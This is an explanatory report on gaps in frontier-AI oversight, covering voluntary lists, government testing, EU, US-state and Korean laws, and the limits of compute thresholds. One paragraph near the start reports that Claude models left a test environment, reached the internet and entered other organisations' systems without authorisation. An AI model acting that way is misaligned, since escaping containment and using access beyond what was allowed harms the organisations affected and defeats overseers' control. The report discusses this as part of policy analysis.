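# Dangerous AI capabilities from developers outside the recognised frontier labs

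## What does oversight of frontier AI cover, and who stands outside it?

Oversight of frontier AI is the collection of laws, voluntary commitments and government testing agreements that apply to the most capable AI models. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. Whether it applies to a developer usually depends on either how much computation went into its model or whether the company is on a list of those that governments and the industry regard as leaders. The frontier labs are the companies that nearly everyone would put on such a list, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone else who builds AI models is an outside developer, whether a hedge fund with a price-prediction model, a game studio with a model that plays its games, or a biology start-up with a dozen staff. The worry is that an outside developer could build a dangerous model that neither criterion would catch.

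### Models, compute and danger

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can write code, translate letters and answer questions about chemistry. A specialised model does one kind of task or handles one kind of data, such as protein structures or share prices.

The border between them is blurry because of how developers build models. They first train a model on a very large body of data, which sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what it does. They then post-train it, which means training it further to add or sharpen abilities, and this usually costs far less than the first stage. A different company can do the post-training. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A firm can post-train one of these on its own data to get a tool that does one job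 well and keeps most of the model's general abilities. Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For language models there is a standard rule of thumb. Each parameter costs about six operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So:

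training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common threats in those policies were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies also track whether a model can copy itself across servers, manipulate people at scale, or deceive its developers.

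Much of the concern about biology is about novices. OpenAI judged that its early-2025 deep research tool, before the company added safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives someone with basic training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat.

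Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that two defensive pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible security weaknesses (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A cyberattacker with a similar model could run a similar search.

AI models have also already acted beyond human control. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly, because a model that could do an expert researcher's work might make all the other capabilities arrive sooner. A company could want such a model purely for its own use.

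### Why oversight was aimed at a few companies

Oversight focused on frontier developers partly because they were easy to identify. The largest training runs take tens of thousands of specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so few companies could attempt one. Frontier models also pose less familiar risks than models that match last year's best, because nobody knows beforehand what a model more capable than all its predecessors will be able to do.

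Applying frontier rules to every developer would also burden companies that don't need them. A retailer with a modest forecasting model, for example, has no use for a biosecurity team. *What are frontier AI models*, a memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, makes this case for the United States. It favours strict, enforceable guardrails but warns that a "punitive dragnet" would slow the government's own learning and push innovation abroad. It treats the exact definition of a frontier model as less important than whether a policy captures the most worrying capabilities.

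That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it assumes that dangerous capabilities arrive first in the largest general-purpose models, which a specialised model with a dangerous ability would disprove. It also assumes that everybody already knows who builds the largest models, which would be false if a trading firm had quietly trained a large general-purpose model.

### Who is on the lists

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that member companies set up in 2023 and fund through fees. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

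The twelve-month clause broadens the definition. A model finished in December 2026 has to beat only what was in wide use by December 2025, so a developer half a year behind the leaders can still qualify. The alternative test, on high-risk capabilities, could cover a general-purpose model that is mediocre at most things but exceptional at virology. Neither test depends on compute or the developer's industry, so on paper a hedge fund's model could count as a frontier model.

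To join the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge their risks, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. In mid-2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum cannot force companies to apply, and a firm that would rather not discuss its models has little reason to do so.

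Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to be open about their approach to safety and to set up accountable governance. According to the UK government's announcement, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The signatories included China's Zhipu.ai as well as American and Middle Eastern companies, and four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published the kind of safety policy the commitments call for.

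Those policies vary a good deal, so a company's place on the list is weak evidence that it is closely scrutinised. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, and eight specify conditions under which they would halt development. The policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but mostly different from the ones that motivated the summit.

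Governments also test models by agreement with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give the centre versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do.

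The centre's position has since become less secure. By November 2026 it apparently had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A body in this state seems unlikely to seek out developers who have not approached it.

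Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and its access depends partly on Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had checked them. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Microsoft also has a testing agreement with the British institute. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* includes Google and xAI in the British arrangement, but the American announcement covers only the American centre.

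The newest list is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) noted that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that in December the six agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord creates no legal duty, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

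| Company | Forum member, mid-2025 | Published safety policy, December 2025 | US testing agreement, May 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
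| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | No | Yes | No | No |

Only three companies appear in every column, so membership of "the recognised set" is clear for those three and less clear for the others. None of the twelve is mainly a trading firm, a game studio or a robotics company. The set can include small firms such as Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, but Magic published its policy voluntarily.

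In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so an outside developer could not have read it to find out whether it applied.

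### Four ways to be outside

A developer can fall outside this oversight because its model is not general-purpose. The Forum's definition excludes specialised models however capable they are, so even the world's best protein-design model would not count as a frontier model. Among the twelve, the Emirati company G42 is a partial exception. It mentions biological design tools in its policy, but acknowledges that researchers have done less work on evaluating them or reducing their risks.

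A company may also fall outside oversight because its training compute is below the threshold. This can happen when the model is small, or when the company started from someone else's open-weight model and used little compute of its own on post-training.

A company may also escape some oversight because it is on no list, or because it earns too little to face the heavier duties of a law with a revenue test, such as California's. Every list described above depends on companies volunteering or being invited. A large trading firm might easily exceed any revenue threshold and still never be invited.

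The remaining way to stand outside oversight is to keep the model in-house. Models usually attract attention when they are released, because customers use them, researchers probe them, and journalists write about their benchmark scores. CAISI has seen unreleased models, but only because their developers handed them over. A firm that uses its model solely to trade or to design its own products may never release it. In-house use differs from the other three problems because a law may well apply to the model while nobody outside the company knows it exists.

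A developer can fall outside oversight in more than one of these ways. A biotechnology start-up that adapts an open protein model for its own drug programme falls outside in all four. A wealthy trading firm that trained a very large general-purpose model for its own analysts would fall outside in only two, because it is on no list and releases nothing. A compute threshold could still cover the firm if someone reported the training run.

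Developers outside the recognised set may still be regulated. American securities rules require brokers with direct access to a market to keep risk controls on the orders they send, including those generated by algorithms. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many diagnostic programs as medical devices. Makers of robots answer to product-safety and workplace-safety authorities. In several respects these supervisors have more power over an outside developer than anyone has over the signatories of a voluntary accord, because they can inspect, fine and in some cases stop a sale. They use that power against harms long familiar in their own fields, such as disorderly markets, misdiagnosed patients and crushed hands. An examiner who reviews a trading model will want to know what happens when it sends a thousand bad orders in a second, but has no particular reason to test whether it can also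 break into a hospital's network.

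## Which developers do current laws actually reach?

The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for developers of very capable AI models. These laws apply to any developer whose model meets their definitions, so a trading firm with such a model is covered just as OpenAI is, whether or not it thinks of itself as an AI company. But the definitions depend on the kind of model as well as its training compute, and many developers outside the recognised frontier labs build kinds of models that the laws don't cover, however much compute they use.

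### Europe's test for a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily tell whether a model meets that definition, so the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published a simpler test in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

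Developers use roughly 10²³ floating-point operations to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because the Commission thinks no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

The test is only indicative, and it can fail in both directions. A model that passes it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose. A model that fails it but turns out to be broadly capable is. The Commission works through several examples, most of them at 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the line:

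- A model trained specifically to play chess or video games is outside, because it generates neither language nor images from text and does only one kind of thing.
- A model of weather patterns or physical systems is outside for the same reasons.
- A model that transcribes speech does produce text, so it passes the numerical test. The Commission still excludes it if transcription is all it can do well.

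This reasoning applies to models of any size. A weather model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would also be excluded, as presumably would a model that forecasts prices from market data. The exclusions apply only if the model really is narrow. If a game-playing agent also learned to follow written instructions and operate ordinary software, its developer would have to reconsider whether it was still excluded. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

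### Systemic risk and the power to designate

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can seek an exemption by supplying evidence that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but not by showing that it has good safeguards. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

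The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. No American state law has a similar power, and it is the most promising one in any of these statutes for dealing with a developer nobody expected.

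The Commission's power to designate models is limited, though. It covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission could not designate a protein model that could help design a toxin, even if its test results were alarming. The model's capabilities or impact must also be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise as the field advances. A general-purpose model that matched the best models of two years ago in virology might be dangerous and still not qualify. The Commission would also have to know that the model existed.

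The Commission counts the compute used for the original training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of any private synthetic data, including data the developer discarded. It does not count the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. An outside developer that distils a 10²⁶ FLOP model into a small one therefore counts only its own training compute and, if the parent's outputs are not public, the compute used to generate them, even though the small model may inherit much of the parent's ability.

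Providers in any country come under these rules if they put a model on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Modified models and models that stay in-house

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

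Very little post-training comes near a third. Take an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and a training compute of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. A start-up that trained the model further on a billion tokens of its own would use

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is 5,000 times too little. To reach the line it would need five trillion tokens. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

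Suppose the start-up used its billion tokens to remove the model's refusals to help with weapons. That could change the model's systemic risk enough to make the start-up a provider under the principle, even though it would be far below the one-third figure. A regulator could invoke the principle, since the figure is only indicative, but a start-up reading the guidelines in good faith would probably conclude that it had no duties.

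Developers that use their models only in-house may still have duties under the Act. Those duties apply to models "placed on the market", and models still in research or prototyping are exempt until then. But the Commission treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A fund that managed clients' money with its own large language model could well be covered. A firm that traded only its own capital would have a better case that it isn't covered. However, a market-maker, which stands ready to buy from and sell to others, arguably provides a service to everyone it trades with, and the Commission's guidelines don't settle whether that counts.

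### California's foundation models

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That threshold is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about sixteen times the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model above.

A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The word "designed" makes this definition narrower than the European one, which depends on what a model can do. A company that built a model for one purpose and later found it had general abilities could argue that it never designed the model for generality. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

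The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It is not completely clear how this applies to a start-up that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model already above 10²⁶. The definition of a frontier *model* seems to count the inherited compute, but the law defines a frontier *developer* as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model. The start-up itself has used very little, so the more natural reading is that it isn't a frontier developer.

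A frontier developer's obligations depend on its revenue. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a trading firm or game publisher with $2 billion in sales and a single frontier model would be large. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing would not be.

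Some duties apply before a model is released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. From then on, it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of its models. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of these internal-use risks, by default every three months.

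Other duties begin at deployment, which this law defines as making the model available to a third party. By then, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

California's law therefore does more than might be expected to cover models that a company never releases. A large firm that trained a frontier model solely for its own staff would have to publish a risk framework and send the state regular summaries. A firm below the revenue threshold with the same model would not have to make any routine disclosures until it deployed the model.

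The legislators acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of the statute. They wrote that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. In the meantime, no official can extend the law to such a company. The state's Department of Technology will review the definitions, with the first review due by January 2027, but it will only recommend changes.

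### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the same 10²⁶ compute threshold and $500 million revenue test, and says that later modifications count towards the compute total. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that the most onerous requirements, and the civil enforcement attached to them, apply only to large developers.

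The amendments removed two provisions that mattered for outside developers. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the original act explicitly covered models distilled from larger frontier models if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. It also defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have qualified. Law firms' summaries of the amended definitions include neither provision.

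Unlike California, New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies which only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning isn't on that list, so it is unclear in New York, as in California, whether the law covers a start-up that retrains a very large open-weight model.

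The law firms differ on what connection to New York the law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the law applies to developers who make their models available in the state, which would exclude a model never released outside the company. Morrison Foerster writes that it applies to models developed, deployed or operated there, in whole or in part, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act* quotes similar wording. The quoted wording is better evidence than a paraphrase. If it is right, the law would cover a trading firm in Manhattan with an in-house frontier model.

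Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the law mirrors the other two and again combines a $500 million revenue test with a very high computing-power threshold.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. It requires AI businesses to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and to have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. A decree sets the compute threshold and allows further conditions based on how advanced and how risky the system is.

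The Act refers to AI systems in general, while the California and EU laws refer to foundation or general-purpose models. Its wording could therefore cover a very large specialised model. But its duties fall on businesses that supply AI or offer products and services that use it, so they probably wouldn't apply to a company that used such a model only internally.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed

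The United States had no federal statute of this kind in early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan's office said in a document that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", in Roll Call's wording, which suggests that the draft was aimed at much the same developers as those laws.

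The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July. The bill uses California's definition of a foundation model almost word for word, with the same 10²⁶ threshold. It classifies developers by AI spending as well as revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months and together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

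The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists what each group would have to do. All frontier developers would report safety incidents and publish a transparency report when they deploy a model. Large ones would also publish a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department, undergo a yearly independent audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Very large ones would have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

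The federal bill would change which developers carry the heavier duties. Suppose a trading firm with $20 billion in revenue trained a large language model for its analysts and spent $600 million on AI over three years. It would be a large frontier developer under California law but not under the federal bill. Because the bill would also displace the state laws, the firm would no longer have to publish a framework. A research laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over the same period would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill but not in California.

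The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a frontier developer to suspend development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover a model used only in-house, but not a specialised model or one below the 10²⁶ compute threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to bring in smaller models. The bill also excludes lost share value from property damage, so share losses in a stock-market crash caused by a model would not count towards the $1 billion damage test.

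These terms may change. Targeted News Service carried a release from Trahan on 19 November announcing a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow.

Senators have been negotiating an AI bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the draft would give AI firms a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the duty covered every company that develops AI, it would apply to game studios and biology start-ups, but if it covered only developers above the 10²⁶ compute threshold, it would exclude nearly all of them.

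The White House has relied on executive action and voluntary arrangements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the executive order on advanced AI innovation and security to 1 June. The White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities had still not been published in September, and it would bind only the companies that chose to join.

### Five hypothetical developers

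The table shows how the three best-documented laws apply to five invented cases. The trading firm's model forecasts prices from market data. The game studio trained its chatbot from scratch and offers it in Europe. The recommender ranks videos or products, and the biology laboratory has a small model of protein sequences. The New York column shows how the law applies once it is in force.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
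|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm with an in-house price model above 10²⁶ FLOP | No. The model generates no language and does one kind of task | No. It is not a foundation model, whatever the firm's revenue | No, for the same reason |
| Game studio with a chatbot at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, as a general-purpose model. Systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates it | No. It has about a fourteenth of the compute required | No, for the same reason |
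| Platform with a recommender | No, at any amount of compute | No. Its output is not general | No, for the same reason |
| Start-up post-training an open-weight model | Usually no. Yes if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Probably no, unless its own compute exceeds 10²⁶ | Probably no, with the same doubt about very large originals |
| Small biology laboratory | Almost certainly no, because the model is narrow | No, on both compute and type of model | No. Universities doing academic research are exempt anyway |

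The only clear case of coverage is the game studio in Europe, where its duties are fairly light. It must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply at the systemic-risk threshold, which the chatbot would reach with another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, because the Commission counts compute over the model's whole life. The studio might argue that a chatbot that only plays characters in a game is too narrow to be general-purpose, but that would be hard to sustain if players could get it to write code.

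A small change in the facts would reverse the trading firm's result in California. If the firm trained a single model on news, company filings, computer code and prices for its analysts to query, that would be a foundation model. With more than $500 million in revenue, the firm would be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework and give the state regular summaries of internal risks, even if no outsider ever used the model. In Europe, its legal position would depend on whether it traded for clients.

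A platform that rebuilt its recommender around a large language model could also fall under the European rules, because it would be using the model for a process essential to its service. California's law would still apply only if training the new model took more than 10²⁶ operations.

The biology laboratory is the hardest of the five to bring under any of these laws. If its model is good only at proteins, the Commission's treatment of transcription models suggests that the model would be excluded as narrow, even if it is large enough and generates language. A lawyer might argue that it does generate language, because a protein sequence is a string of letters and the Commission includes computer code in its definition of text. Expert-level help with a biological weapon comes first in California's list of catastrophic risks, but the list applies only to frontier models, which the laboratory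 doesn't have.

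## How well does training compute identify dangerous models?

Compute thresholds use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are much harder to determine, especially before the model exists. Whether the thresholds would identify a dangerous model from an outside developer depends on how closely training compute tracks capability.

### The case for compute

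Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a detailed case for using training compute to identify potentially dangerous models. They start from scaling laws. Across many models, researchers have found that more training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more able. A more able model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. People will also rely on it more, so its failures matter more.

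Training compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and must do so anyway to plan its budget, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the data or the design. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $70 million at 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million at 10²⁵, using what they call an optimistic assumption about the price of renting chips.

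Two of these advantages are weaker for the developers this report covers. A start-up could not pay a $70 million bill, but a large trading firm or game publisher could. The outside check works best if the developer rents its computers, because a company with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report on it.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or banks can cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as an "initial filter". A model above the threshold should get regulators' attention and be tested, and its safeguards should then depend mostly on the test results. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a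 set concentration before doing a full risk assessment.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and concluded that hard-coded thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued in part that a model's abilities depend on how people run it as well as on how its developer trained it. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some real difficulties but misjudged the purpose of thresholds. If a threshold is used only to choose who gets a closer look, it doesn't have to track risk very precisely.

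California's governor commissioned a group of academics to advise the state on frontier AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that training compute is easy to measure and to estimate in advance, and that outsiders may be able to verify it. But they note that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, so a threshold chosen for chatbots means little for other models. Better algorithms also keep making the threshold out of date, and compute doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model. They add two newer problems, which are that developers are shifting computation from training to answering queries, and that nobody has a simple way to account for distillation or for training data generated by other models.

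Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't use compute thresholds alone, and that if they use them at all, the thresholds are probably best used as a first screen that takes little effort. Heim and Koessler take a very similar position. Hooker mainly objects to writing a fixed number into law, and Heim and Koessler also want regulators to revise the number over time. None of them treats compute as a measure of risk.

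The idea of a first filter answers only part of the objection. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer does some paperwork and the tests then clear the model, but nobody tests a dangerous model that the filter misses. The filter's value for outside developers therefore depends on how much it misses. Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and leave them partly to other regulation. The European Commission can designate general-purpose models below the compute threshold, but no American state can.

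### How to estimate a model's training compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token can be written as

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, with repeats counted each time.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the research group Epoch AI's figure.

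The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but send each token through only a few of them. If a model has a trillion parameters, with 40 billion active for any one token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³), or 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every parameter were active, it would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A trillion-parameter model trained on this much data could therefore fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk or above California's much higher threshold, depending on how many of its parameters are active.

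The formula covers pretraining, the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, now a major part of post-training, needs a separate count. The model writes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the ones that succeeded. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more.

Developers of closed models seldom publish N or D, so outsiders have to estimate compute. Epoch AI sometimes does this from the number of chips and the length of the run, and sometimes from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above Europe's threshold, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI's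 estimate ranges from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which includes the American threshold. If a company keeps its model in-house, there may be no benchmark scores to work from.

### Why a fixed line catches less each year

Algorithmic progress, which includes better designs, better data and more efficient ways to train, keeps reducing the compute needed for any given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will fall tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years, or about 2.1 years when r = 3. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 would take 10²⁵ in early 2029 and 10²⁴ in early 2031.

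A threefold annual rate is close to a past estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their estimates of the halving time ranged from five to fourteen months, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

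Training efficiency is probably improving faster now. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change coming around April 2024. Some of that growth came from bigger training runs rather than efficiency. Falling prices also suggest faster improvement. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) puts the fall at about thirteenfold a year. But that is the price of using a model, which also drops when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. Neither the index nor the price data directly measures the rate for training. Together they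 suggest that the fast end of the older range, a tenfold fall in about 1.4 years, is a better guide to 2026 than the middle.

Chips are also improving, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the threefold rate, that would cut the computing cost of training an ability from $70 million to about $3.5 million in some two years, an amount a mid-sized game studio could afford.

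There is already evidence that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold misses frontier models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

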